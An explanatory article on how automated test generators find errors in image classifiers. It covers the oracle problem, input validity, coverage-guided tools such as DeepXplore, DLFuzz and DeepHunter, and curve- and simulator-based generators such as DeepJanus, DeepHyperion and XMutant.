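# Generating test inputs for image classifiers beyond known-label starting images

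## What does a test generator do, and why does it start from an image with a known label?

A test input generator is a program that makes new inputs intended to expose errors in a trained model. For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, the inputs are images, and an error means that the classifier puts one in the wrong class. The field is young: *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) found that 85% of the 144 papers it surveyed on testing machine-learning systems had appeared since 2016.

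Most generators alter an existing image to find errors in a classifier, called the classifier under test. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a handwritten 9 that the classifier labels correctly. After a slight alteration, people still see a 9, but the classifier returns a different digit.

A classifier's last step, softmax, gives each class a score between 0 and 1, with all the scores adding up to 1. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Suppose the original 9 gets 0.95 for "9" and 0.03 for "4". If the altered version gets 0.44 for "9" and 0.51 for "4", the prediction has changed to 4 and the image has crossed the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. A generator can also use the scores to guide its search. The gap between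 the score for the right class and the highest score for any other class shrinks as an image nears the boundary, so the generator can keep the alterations that narrow the gap and drop the rest.

### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set, the collected images they didn't use for training. These images come from the same source as the training images and share their peculiarities. Zhang and colleagues note that test data usually don't fully represent the data a system will later receive.

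Four public datasets recur in this research. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each centred on a black background. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 600,000 colour crops of digits from house-number plates, sometimes with a neighbouring digit in view. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet, in the 1,000-class version that testers use, has 1,431,167 larger photographs of things such as cats and pizzas. MNIST has no digits on grey backgrounds, so a near-perfect score on it is no evidence of how a classifier handles them.

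A generator can produce more test images than anyone could collect by hand. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, tested an MNIST classifier with 99.15% accuracy on its validation images. Their generator drew new digits at random, each for a requested class. It drew 300,256 digits in about six minutes, and the classifier got 1,000 of them wrong. Inspecting those 1,000 by hand took 28 minutes and left 663 valid failures. The rest confused even people or had the wrong label. The classifier's error rate was lower on the generated digits (about 0.33%) than on the validation images (0.85%), so the generated digits were not harder on average. The generator found hundreds of valid failures because it drew so many digits.

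The altered 9 and the newly drawn digits serve somewhat different purposes. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) distinguishes robustness testing, which stresses a classifier with changes that preserve an image's meaning, from generalisation testing, which looks for novel images that are still valid. Both kinds of testing need a correct answer to compare with the classifier's prediction.

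### The oracle problem

In software engineering, a test oracle is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the correct output for a new input. A square-root function is easy to check by squaring its result and comparing that with the input, but no such formula decides whether an array of pixels shows a 9. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, point out that decades of progress in generating test inputs did nothing to solve the problem of checking the outputs, and that when no automatic oracle is adequate, a human must ultimately supply the answer. Zhang and colleagues consider the problem especially bad for machine-learning programs, citing Davis and Weyuker's remark that nobody would need to write such programs if they already had the right answers.

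Starting from a known label is an easy way around this problem. A seed is the starting point that a generator modifies, and a labelled seed is an image whose correct class someone has already recorded, usually one taken from the dataset. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes the routine. The generator makes a small change to the seed's pixels, the control points of a vector drawing or the settings of a simulator, and assumes that the old label still holds. Any other prediction counts as a failure, so no person has to check the image. At the 1.7 seconds per image that Byun and Rayadurgam's inspection took, checking all 300,256 of their digits would have taken about 142 hours. Critics object that starting from labelled seeds keeps testing close to them.

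The assumption that the label stays the same can also fail, even for small changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. They then built 100 altered images for each of several limits on the size of the change and asked people to label them, counting a success when at least roughly 70% agreed on a new digit. The method succeeded on 55% of the images when it aimed to change as few pixels as possible, and on 37% when it could change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Images that people made by hand under the same 0.4 limit succeeded 88% of the time. Unaltered digits never changed class. Because the researchers were trying to change the label, these percentages don't measure how often an ordinary generator changes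 it by accident. They do show that limiting pixel changes to a size that researchers commonly used on MNIST doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

A perfect measure of "small" would repair the method, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that one is out of reach in practice because finding it is as hard as solving the classification task. Under such a measure, every image would lie closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had it could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, which would leave nothing to test. A generator only needs a step short enough to preserve the true class of each particular seed, though shorter steps reach fewer errors.

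### Validity, realism and label preservation

An altered image can also stop showing anything the task covers. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently assign it one of the task's classes. Conventional programs often reject invalid inputs (a square-root function can raise an error when given a negative number), but a neural network accepts any array of the right dimensions. An animal classifier given a picture of a car will still return an animal, because its softmax output has no option for "none of these".

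Validity is different from realism. In Riccio and Tonella's example, a digitally modified dog is a valid input if it is still recognisable as an animal, even if it looks extremely unrealistic. A flawless photograph of a car is invalid for the same animal classifier. Merabishvili and colleagues require a valid image to be plausible as well as recognisable, so their definition includes some realism. People can also disagree about whether an image is "confidently" recognisable. When Riccio and Tonella showed generated house numbers to pairs of people, the two agreed on whether an image was valid only about three times in four.

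An altered image is label-preserving if people still assign it to its seed's class. Tramèr and colleagues' notation helps distinguish this from validity. In their notation, O is an ideal human labeller that gives every image either its true class or a "garbage class" for images nobody can label. Let y be the seed's label, x′ the altered image and f(x′) the classifier's prediction. Suppose the generator reports a failure because f(x′) ≠ y. There are three possibilities, which Maryam and colleagues illustrate with three misclassified digits.

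- O(x′) = y. The altered 9 is still a 9 to people, so the image is valid and label-preserving and the classifier is wrong. This is a true failure.
- O(x′) is another class. The alteration has turned the 9 into, say, a legible 4. The image is valid, but a classifier that answers 4 is right, and the mistake lies in the expected label.
- O(x′) is the garbage class. The image is invalid, and no answer from the list of digits would have been correct.

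Only true failures are sound evidence against the classifier, but the generator's own count includes all three kinds. Counting only true failures is a little strict. If the 9 has become a 4 and the classifier answers 7, the classifier has still made an error. The usual tally of true failures excludes this error, which differs from the one the generator reported.

People generally have to sort the outcomes. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes manual inspection of generated images as common practice, with people judging whether each image is recognisable and can be labelled confidently. Automatic substitutes exist but have substantial error rates. In an experiment in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026), seven participants judged 699 generated images, and an automatic detector checked the same images for the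 intended object. The detector agreed with the participants on 521 images, rejected 99 that did contain the object, and accepted 79 that did not.

### How little of pixel space is valid

Invalid images are more than a minor nuisance because almost no combinations of pixels show anything. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. In *80 million tiny images*, which describes the collection from which CIFAR-10 takes its pictures, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman estimate that there are about 10^7400 possible images of this size and that a person sees about 10^11 frames in a hundred years. Most of the possible images look like white noise, and only a tiny fraction are natural images. Valid inputs for one task, such as telling ten digits apart, are rarer still.

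Researchers often describe natural images as lying on or near a manifold, a thin curved surface in the space of all pixel combinations. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent quantities needed to specify a point on it. For digits, these might include slant and stroke thickness, though the estimates do not identify them. One way to estimate the dimension is to count the neighbours within some radius of a point and see how the count grows with the radius. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applies a statistical version of this idea to the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. The table lists its estimates beside the accuracy of the classifiers that Maryam and colleagues tested.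 The estimates are ranges because the result depends on how many neighbours the calculation uses, here from 3 to 20.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Intrinsic dimension (Pope and colleagues) | Classifier accuracy (Maryam and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 99.46% |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9–19 | 95.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 86.38% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 75.00% |

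The manifold picture is an approximation, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial. They tested their method on artificial photographs of dogs with ten adjustable quantities, and its estimates were around ten. Other methods give similar estimates for MNIST. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites one estimate of nine and another of at most ten.

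These figures describe the images in the datasets, which are only some of the valid ones. Tramèr and colleagues stress that people can agree on the label of many images that the data source would never produce. For example, a 9 on a speckled grey background is perfectly legible but far from anything in MNIST. The valid region is therefore larger than the data manifold but still a tiny part of pixel space, so a generator that altered pixels freely would soon leave it. To help avoid this, a generator can stay near a seed or use a model that has learned roughly where the images lie.

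### Models that produce images

A generative model is trained on images and can produce new ones that resemble them. It turns a latent vector, which is a list of numbers, into an image, and the set of all such vectors is its latent space. A test generator can use a latent vector as its seed and alter the vector instead of the pixels. Some generative models also accept a class or a written description of what to draw, which is called conditioning. Three types of generative model matter for testing.

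A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pushes the latent vectors towards a simple bell-shaped distribution, so the latent space has few gaps and nearby vectors give similar images. Because a VAE has an encoder, a tester can feed it a real image with a known label and use the resulting vector as a seed. VAE images tend to be less realistic than those from the other two types, especially for complex subjects.

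A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random latent vectors into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, so each must improve as the other does. GAN images often look more realistic than a VAE's, but training can be unstable, and the generator may produce only a narrow range of images, a problem called mode collapse. A standard GAN has no encoder, so the seed is usually a random vector, and conditioning sets the class.

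A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds noise to images step by step until almost nothing else is left, and the network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new image, the model starts from noise and repeatedly removes some of it, often guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, the model that Maryam and colleagues used, does this in a latent space and decodes the final vector into pixels. The repetition makes it slow. It took nearly a second to produce one MNIST-style digit, while their VAE or GAN took less than a thousandth of a second. A latent space can also be larger than the pixel space it stands in for. Their GAN described a digit with 100 numbers, while Stable Diffusion's latent vector had 16,384, about twenty times the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

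## How do generators that change pixels work?

Early test generators for image classifiers, such as DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepHunter from 2017 and 2018, directly altered the pixels of an existing image without using a generative model. Researchers have since moved towards other kinds of generator, but they still recognise errors in the ways these tools introduced.

### DeepXplore

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested three classifiers at once for each image dataset. The three did the same job but differed in design. The program starts from an image that all three put in the same class and changes it until one of them disagrees with the others.

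The program also has a second goal, which is to raise neuron coverage. A neuron is a unit of the network that combines numbers from earlier units into one output. It counts as activated when its output exceeds a threshold t. The neuron coverage of a set of test images is the share of the network's neurons that at least one of the images activates:

coverage = (neurons with output above t for at least one image) / (all neurons)

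The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. A line that no test runs may hide a bug. Code coverage is useless for a neural network because almost any image runs every line. Ten random inputs ran 100% of the code in every network that Pei and colleagues tested, but never activated more than 34% of the neurons.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates neuron coverage with a network of six neurons. For one input, four neurons have outputs above 0, so coverage at a threshold of 0 is 4/6, or 67%. Only one output is above 0.75, so coverage at that threshold is 1/6, or 17%. If a second input activated three of the same four neurons and one new one, the two inputs together would cover 5/6 at the threshold of 0. A third input that activated only those five neurons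 would add nothing to coverage, even if the network misclassified it.

DeepXplore combines both goals in one formula. Let c be the class on which the networks agree at the start, and let F_k(x)[c] be the score that network k gives this class for image x. The program picks one network j at random, along with a neuron n that no image has activated yet, whose output is f_n(x). It then changes the image to increase

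obj(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

The sum is large while the other networks still recognise the original class. The middle term raises the objective when network j loses confidence in that class, and the last term raises it when the new neuron activates. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. For images, Pei and colleagues mostly used 1 and 0.1. Suppose three networks give "9" scores of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90, and j is the third. With λ₁ = 1 and without the neuron term, the objective is 0.95 + 0.97 − 0.90 = 1.02. If a change to the image brings the scores to 0.90, 0.92 and 0.40, the objective rises to 1.42.

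To find such a change, the program uses gradient ascent. The gradient contains one number for each pixel, showing how fast the objective would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Computing it requires access to the networks' internal weights. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for the current image.
2. Modify the gradient so that the change obeys a chosen constraint.
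3. Add a multiple of the modified gradient to the image.
4. Run all the networks on the result. If network j now disagrees with the rest, save the image and go on to the next seed.

Without a constraint on the pixel changes, the result could be arbitrary noise. Pei and colleagues used three constraints that imitate conditions that affect cameras. The lighting constraint makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. The occlusion constraint confines all changes to one small rectangle, which the program can place anywhere. The third, which later researchers call blackout, darkens several tiny squares to imitate dirt on the lens.

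These constraints control the kind of change more than its total size. Under the lighting constraint, for example, the image can only get uniformly brighter or darker, but the algorithm limits how much only by keeping pixel values in the legal range. From 2,000 seeds, the program found 827 to 1,968 disagreements for each of the three MNIST networks and at least 1,969 for each of the three ImageNet networks. It took about a second per image on a laptop.

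### Disagreement as the oracle

Differential testing compares programs that should behave alike, which offers a way around the oracle problem. Software engineers had used it on compilers and PDF viewers before DeepXplore applied it to neural networks. DeepXplore's seed images therefore need no labels, and the networks only have to agree on them at the start.

When two classifiers put the same valid image in different classes, at least one of them is wrong. This is true even if the alteration has turned a 9 into a legible 4, so differential testing can use changes that don't preserve the label. The image must still be valid, because a disagreement about a meaningless smudge isn't evidence that either network is wrong.

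When networks disagree about an image, you can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong, so Pei and colleagues labeled the new images by majority vote. They added 100 of these images to the training data of three MNIST networks, and accuracy improved by 1–3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images (images with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier).

Differential testing also misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues think this is rarely a problem because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But networks trained on the same dataset can make the same mistakes because of gaps in the data, such as MNIST's lack of digits on grey backgrounds.

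The method can also fail when the networks are too similar. Pei and colleagues compared one MNIST network with variants of it. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, the program needed 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. When they differed by 100 images, it needed 616, and when they differed by a single image, it found none in 1,000 steps.

### DLFuzz

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for a second network. Their program compares the classifier's prediction for the altered image with its prediction for the original. Let c now be the score of the originally predicted class, c₁ to c_k the next highest scores, and n₁ to n_m the outputs of some neurons that the program has selected for activation. DLFuzz follows the gradient of

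obj = (c₁ + … + c_k) − c + λ · (n₁ + … + n_m)

By default it uses four rival classes and ten neurons. Raising the objective pushes the image towards the decision boundary and also tends to increase neuron coverage.

DLFuzz needs no labels either. If the seed and the altered image show the same thing but the classifier gives them different answers, at least one answer must be wrong. Unlike a disagreement between networks, this reasoning fails if the alteration has changed what the image shows. If the classifier misreads the seed, DLFuzz can also report a failure on an image that the classifier got right, for example when it labels a 9 as a 4 and then, after a little noise is added, correctly answers 9. A tester who wants to count true failures therefore still needs labelled seeds that the classifier gets right. For their comparison of generators, Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to look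 for misclassifications by a single network, so their version depends on the seed's label too.

Guo and colleagues limited the noise using L2 distance, which combines the squared changes of all the pixels. An altered image becomes a new starting point only if it adds enough coverage and lies less than 0.02 from the original. The program measures from the original, not the previous version, so many small changes can't add up to a large one. The pseudocode doesn't apply this limit to the failures, which can lie further out. On two MNIST networks, the failures' average distance was 0.28 and 0.27, compared with 8.26 for DeepXplore's images.

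With 20 seeds per network, DLFuzz found 135% to 585% more failures than DeepXplore. The comparison somewhat favors DLFuzz because DLFuzz can collect several failures from one seed. In one published example, both tools make a classifier misread a 9 as a 4, but only DeepXplore's alteration is visible. Guo and colleagues looked through all 366 of their failures and found no image whose true class had changed.

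### DeepHunter

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) adapts fuzzing, an established software-testing method that runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a queue of inputs to alter. When an altered input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the queue so that later alterations can build on it. DeepHunter does the same with neurons instead of lines of code. Its alterations are random, so it doesn't need gradients, but it must be able to read the neurons' outputs.

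For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the queue starts with 1,000 images that the classifier gets right, in ten batches of 100. The program takes a batch, preferring those it has used least, and randomly transforms some of the images in it. The transformations can change an image's brightness, contrast, blur or noise, or they can shift, scale, shear or rotate it. If the classifier's answer changes, the program saves the image as a failure and doesn't alter it again. The remaining images form a new batch, which joins the queue only if it raises coverage.

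Repeated random changes would soon ruin an image, so DeepHunter limits them in two ways. First, it allows only one geometric change (a shift, scaling, shear or rotation) between a seed and any of its descendants. Second, it compares each new image with the seed, or with the geometrically changed seed if there is one, so that the pixels line up. The new image passes if it meets either of these conditions, where α and β are settings between 0 and 1:

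- The number of changed pixels is less than α times the total. These pixels may change by any amount.
- No pixel has changed by as much as β × 255, where 255 is the full range from black to white.

With β = 0.2, for instance, the second condition requires every pixel to change by less than 51. A pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 50 and 150, however many brightness changes the image goes through. Repeated mutation can therefore explore images near the seed but can't move steadily away from it. An image can be rotated only once, though that rotation may change many pixels.

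The conditions don't guarantee that the original label still fits the changed image. Any α above 2.6% would allow the 20-pixel change that Tramèr and colleagues used to turn a 3 into a 5.

### Does raising neuron coverage find more errors?

All three tools rely on the idea that a test should activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. The usual reason, given in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, is that neuron states that familiar images rarely produce are more likely to accompany errors on unfamiliar images. Pei and colleagues add that a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same underlying error in slightly different images.

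Pei and colleagues' own experiment gives this idea mixed support. In each of three runs, they compared DeepXplore with and without the coverage term on 2,000 MNIST seeds. The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%. They accept this reduction because the images became 7–30% more diverse on their measure. But that measure is the average pixel difference between each generated image and its seed, so the increase shows only that the images moved further from their seeds, not that they differed more from one another or exposed different errors.

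Xie and colleagues compared six coverage measures in DeepHunter on seven networks. Plain neuron coverage led to about 19,500 failures, while the others led to between 34,600 and 54,200. On one CIFAR-10 network, plain neuron coverage led to none. After 24 batches no altered image activated a new neuron, so the queue stopped growing and the program could only make single changes to images it already had. The other measures make finer distinctions. One divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and another counts outputs outside the usual range. Every run used some form of coverage, so the comparison can't show whether coverage works better than random mutation.

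Harel-Canada and colleagues tested more directly whether test suites with higher coverage find more errors. They took two standard methods for making adversarial images and added a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly over the neurons in a layer, which raises coverage. With different settings, they generated 2,095 test suites containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks. Of 64 results, two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the naturalness of the images in one result and a negative one in 44, though they scored naturalness automatically rather than asking people. They say that they found a lack of correlation and that coverage may still be useful, but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

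One likely reason is that the two goals compete. When a method is allowed to change an image only slightly, changes that activate a new neuron may have little effect on the prediction. This would also explain why DeepXplore found fewer disagreements with the coverage term switched on.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors found in earlier studies more likely resulted from the adversarial search that produced the images than from high coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites results that fit this explanation. Coverage correlated with the number of errors when the test set included adversarial images, but researchers found no significant correlation for natural ones.

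*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) reports that methods that follow the gradient towards an error uncovered more defects than coverage-guided generation did. But according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), retraining a network on the gradient methods' images doesn't repair the defects that coverage-guided generation finds. The two approaches therefore seem to expose partly different errors, so a tester might have reason to use both.

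Newer coverage measures also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading one called NLC, which measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. Suppose two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the test set still contains the first two. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring images that don't raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the images. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. Plain neuron coverage has neither problem, because a neuron counts as covered once any image activates it. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends coverage to models that process text.

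### Which of the tools are still in use?

Riccio and Tonella included DeepXplore and DLFuzz in their 2022 comparison of five generators. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) still used DeepHunter as a baseline, comparing it with another pixel-changing tool and two that use generative models.

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, no longer used any of the three and compared their new generator only with others that search a latent space. But they kept both older ways of detecting an error without a label, counting a failure when two models disagree or when one model changes its answer after the input is altered. They interpreted a changed answer more cautiously than Guo and colleagues did, as a sign that the classifier's decision is unstable rather than as proof of a mistake.

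### Security testing and ordinary use

Riccio and Tonella argue that generators that change pixels suit security testing better than functional testing, which checks how a system performs in ordinary use. An attacker can calculate which faint noise will fool a particular classifier on a particular image, but a camera is very unlikely to produce that noise unless it malfunctions. People will give a digit reader unfamiliar handwriting far more often than a familiar 9 with carefully chosen noise, so passing a noise test is weak evidence that it will work well for them.

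This argument applies most clearly to DLFuzz. DeepXplore and DeepHunter imitate lighting changes, dirt on a lens, blur and rotation, which all occur in ordinary use. Pei and colleagues give the example of a self-driving network that correctly steered left on one picture of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. That failure could happen at dusk without an attacker. But these programs choose changes because they cause errors, so the number of failures they find isn't an estimate of how often errors would occur on the road.

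Changing pixels usually preserves an image's label, although Duan and colleagues object that altering pixels directly can noticeably change the image's meaning. In Riccio and Tonella's study, people still saw the original class in 99% of DLFuzz's valid MNIST images and 95% of its valid ImageNet images, but in only 50% of its valid house-number images. The small changes that preserve the label also keep the images close to their seeds, which critics of labelled seeds object to.

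## How do generators that change vector drawings or simulator settings work?

A generator can also edit a description of an image and let another program draw the pixels. For a handwritten digit, the description can be a set of curves. For a street scene, it can be a list of simulator settings, such as camera position and light brightness. Researchers call this approach model-based, where "model" means a description of the possible inputs, not a neural network. The generator can't change pixels independently, but each change alters something a person could name, such as the bend of a stroke or the angle of a bus.

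### From pixels to curves and back

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, introduced DeepJanus, which works on vector drawings of digits and on simulated roads. It changes an MNIST digit in four steps:

1. A tracing program called Potrace reduces the image to pure black and white, removes specks and fits smooth curves to the digit's outline.
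2. DeepJanus picks one of the points that define the curves at random and moves it slightly.
3. Drawing software turns the curves back into pixels.
4. DeepJanus checks that the image has really changed and that the drawing still obeys the rules for a digit. If not, it tries another move.

Each curved piece has a start point P₀, an end point P₃ and two control points, P₁ and P₂, which usually lie off the curve and pull it towards themselves. As t runs from 0 to 1, the curve passes through the points

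B(t) = (1−t)³P₀ + 3(1−t)²t·P₁ + 3(1−t)t²·P₂ + t³P₃

At the middle of the curve (t = ½), each control point has a weight of 3/8. The largest move in the MNIST experiments was 0.6 pixels, so moving one control point shifted the middle of its curve by at most 0.225 pixels. A single move of this size is barely visible, but the search makes thousands of them.

DeepJanus keeps the strokes smooth and the background black, so its digits look like handwriting, whereas DLFuzz's look like noisy copies of the seed. But DeepJanus describes a digit only by its curves, so it can't test a classifier on a 9 with a grey background.

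### DeepJanus and the search for pairs

DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar images on either side of the decision boundary, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong. Riccio and Tonella reason that a failure this close to a correctly handled image is likely to be valid, while a search for failures alone could produce unrecognisable images.

Each pair starts as two copies of a correctly classified seed, one of them slightly altered. Let e(m) be the margin of image m, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, which is negative when the classifier is wrong. For a pair with members m₁ and m₂, DeepJanus pursues two goals:

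- Minimise f₂, which equals e(m₁) · e(m₂) if that product is positive and −1 if it is not.
- Maximise f₁ = (distance to the nearest pair found so far) − k · (distance between m₁ and m₂).

If the two images have margins of 0.40 and 0.10, f₂ is their product, 0.04. A move that pushes the second margin to −0.05 makes the product negative, and f₂ drops to its best value, −1. If further moves make the classifier misread both images, with margins of −0.30 and −0.05, the product is positive again and f₂ rises to 0.015. Pairs with one image on each side of the boundary therefore score better than pairs with both images past it.

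The other goal is to spread the pairs out along the boundary while keeping the two members of each pair close together. Both distances are measured pixel by pixel. For digits, the weight k on the distance within a pair was 0.1, so a unit of distance between pairs counted ten times as much as a unit of distance within a pair.

DeepJanus used the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II to handle the two goals together. In each of 4,000 generations, it altered a population of 100 pairs and favoured those that no other pair beat on both goals. It also stored boundary pairs in an archive, which became the final output. A new pair entered if it lay far enough from every archived pair. Otherwise, DeepJanus compared it with its nearest neighbour in the archive and kept the pair whose members were closer together. To avoid getting stuck, DeepJanus regularly replaced a few of its weakest pairs with new ones,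 starting with seeds that had not yet led to an archived pair.

Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on two versions of the same network, one with 99.11% accuracy and one they had deliberately trained badly, with 84.34%. They expected the weaker network to fail on easier digits, and it did. People still recognised the original digit in 82 of 90 failures from the weaker network, compared with 69 of 90 from the stronger one.

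They also measured the failures' average distance from a plain digit in a computer font, which was 10.60 for the stronger network and 10.33 for the weaker one. The difference was statistically significant over ten runs but under 3%, which is small for two networks whose accuracies differ by 15 percentage points. For DLFuzz's images, the distances did not differ significantly between the networks.

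### DeepHyperion

DeepJanus shows where a classifier starts to fail but doesn't summarise what kinds of digit cause the failures. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same curves and sorts the resulting images into a grid whose axes are features such as slant and stroke thickness. Each cell keeps the worst-behaving image found with that combination of features, the one with the lowest margin e(m).

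To choose the features, three of the researchers looked at MNIST digits and named the ways the digits differed. They looked for formulas that matched their ratings of 630 digits. They measured thickness by counting the pixels brighter than 127 out of 255, which had a correlation of 0.67 with their ratings (1 would be a perfect match). For gaps in the stroke, they added up the distances between consecutive sections of the digit (0.90). For slant, they fitted a straight line through the non-black pixels (0.43). They dropped a fourth feature, smoothness, because they often disagreed about it and their best formula reached only 0.05.

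The program, which follows an existing algorithm called MAP-Elites, fills the grid as follows:

1. Convert the seeds to curves, choose a varied set of them and put each in the cell that matches its features.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its image.
3. Move a point in the copy, redraw it, and measure its features and margin.
4. Put the new image in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds an image with a higher margin. Then return to step 2.

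The search converts a feature value to a grid position by multiplying it by a constant and rounding down. With a constant of 0.1, for example, a digit with 137 bright pixels goes in column 13. The search selects every filled cell with equal probability, so it keeps working on all kinds of digit, not just those hardest to classify. It might turn a thin, upright 5 into a thin, slanted 5 that fills a previously empty cell.

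In hour-long runs that started from images of the digit 5, DeepHyperion produced an average of 7,292 failures with slant and thickness as the axes of its grid, 2,658 with gaps and thickness, and 1,163 with slant and gaps. DLFuzz produced 111 and DeepJanus 43. These totals exaggerate the advantage over DeepJanus, which discards pairs that resemble ones it already has. A fairer comparison counts the grid cells that contain at least one failure. DeepHyperion had more than 100 such cells for every pair of features, more than either of the other tools, though it is designed to fill this grid.

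A developer can use the finished grid to see which features go with errors. For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated the share of generated images that the classifier got wrong. They highlighted cells where this share was above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65%, so that a cell wouldn't be highlighted because of just a few images. Thin, left-leaning digits were among the most likely to be misclassified. As with other searches for errors, though, the shares probably overstate how often the classifier would get ordinary thin, left-leaning 5s wrong.

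Some of the failures may not be true failures. Zohdinasab and colleagues noticed that part of the stroke in some of the bold digits had closed into a circle, so these digits could pass for a 6 or a 9.

### XMutant

DeepJanus and DeepHyperion both move points at random. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) chooses which point to move and where by using an explanation of the classifier's prediction, in the form of a heatmap that scores each pixel's influence. For digits, XMutant computes the heatmaps from the network's gradients, while DeepJanus needs only the network's output scores.

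XMutant divides the heatmap into regions, one around each control point, and gives each point the weight

w = Σ H(p) / d(p)

The sum runs over the pixels p in the region. H(p) is a pixel's heat, and d(p) is its distance from the control point, counted as at least 1. A point close to many hot pixels gets a high weight and is more likely to be chosen. XMutant then moves it towards the region's centre of heat:

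c = Σ H(p) · p / Σ H(p)

If a region had only two warm pixels, at horizontal positions 10 and 12 with heats of 0.2 and 0.8, its centre would be at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6. The move squeezes the part of the stroke that the prediction depends on most.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,977 MNIST digits that the classifier got right. DeepJanus's random moves turned 15% of them into failures within 200 moves and 70% within 1,000. The best kind of heatmap raised these figures to 77% and 99%. Most of the improvement came from the direction of the moves. When the same heatmaps chose the point but the direction was random, only 24% failed within 200 moves and 78% within 1,000.

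Ten people then looked at a sample of the failures. They saw a digit in about 90% of XMutant's images and the original digit in about 70%, so about 30% were not true failures. DeepJanus's images were rated lower, and their ratings fell as the number of moves increased. Guided moves may preserve the label better only because XMutant needs fewer of them.

### How simulator settings become an image

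A renderer is a program that computes a picture of a three-dimensional scene. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, write its settings as

φ = {V, T, B, C, L}

V contains the corner points that make up an object's surface, T contains the textures that cover it, B is the background, C is the camera and L is the lighting. The renderer R turns these settings, φ, into an image R(φ), which the classifier scores. A test generator changes some settings, renders the scene again and reads the new scores.

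Alcorn and colleagues changed only the object's pose, which takes six numbers: three angles of rotation and three distances. Every corner point v moves to

v′ = R_yaw · R_pitch · R_roll · v + s

where the three R's are rotations and s is the shift. All the points move together, so a school bus can turn over or come closer but keeps its shape and colours.

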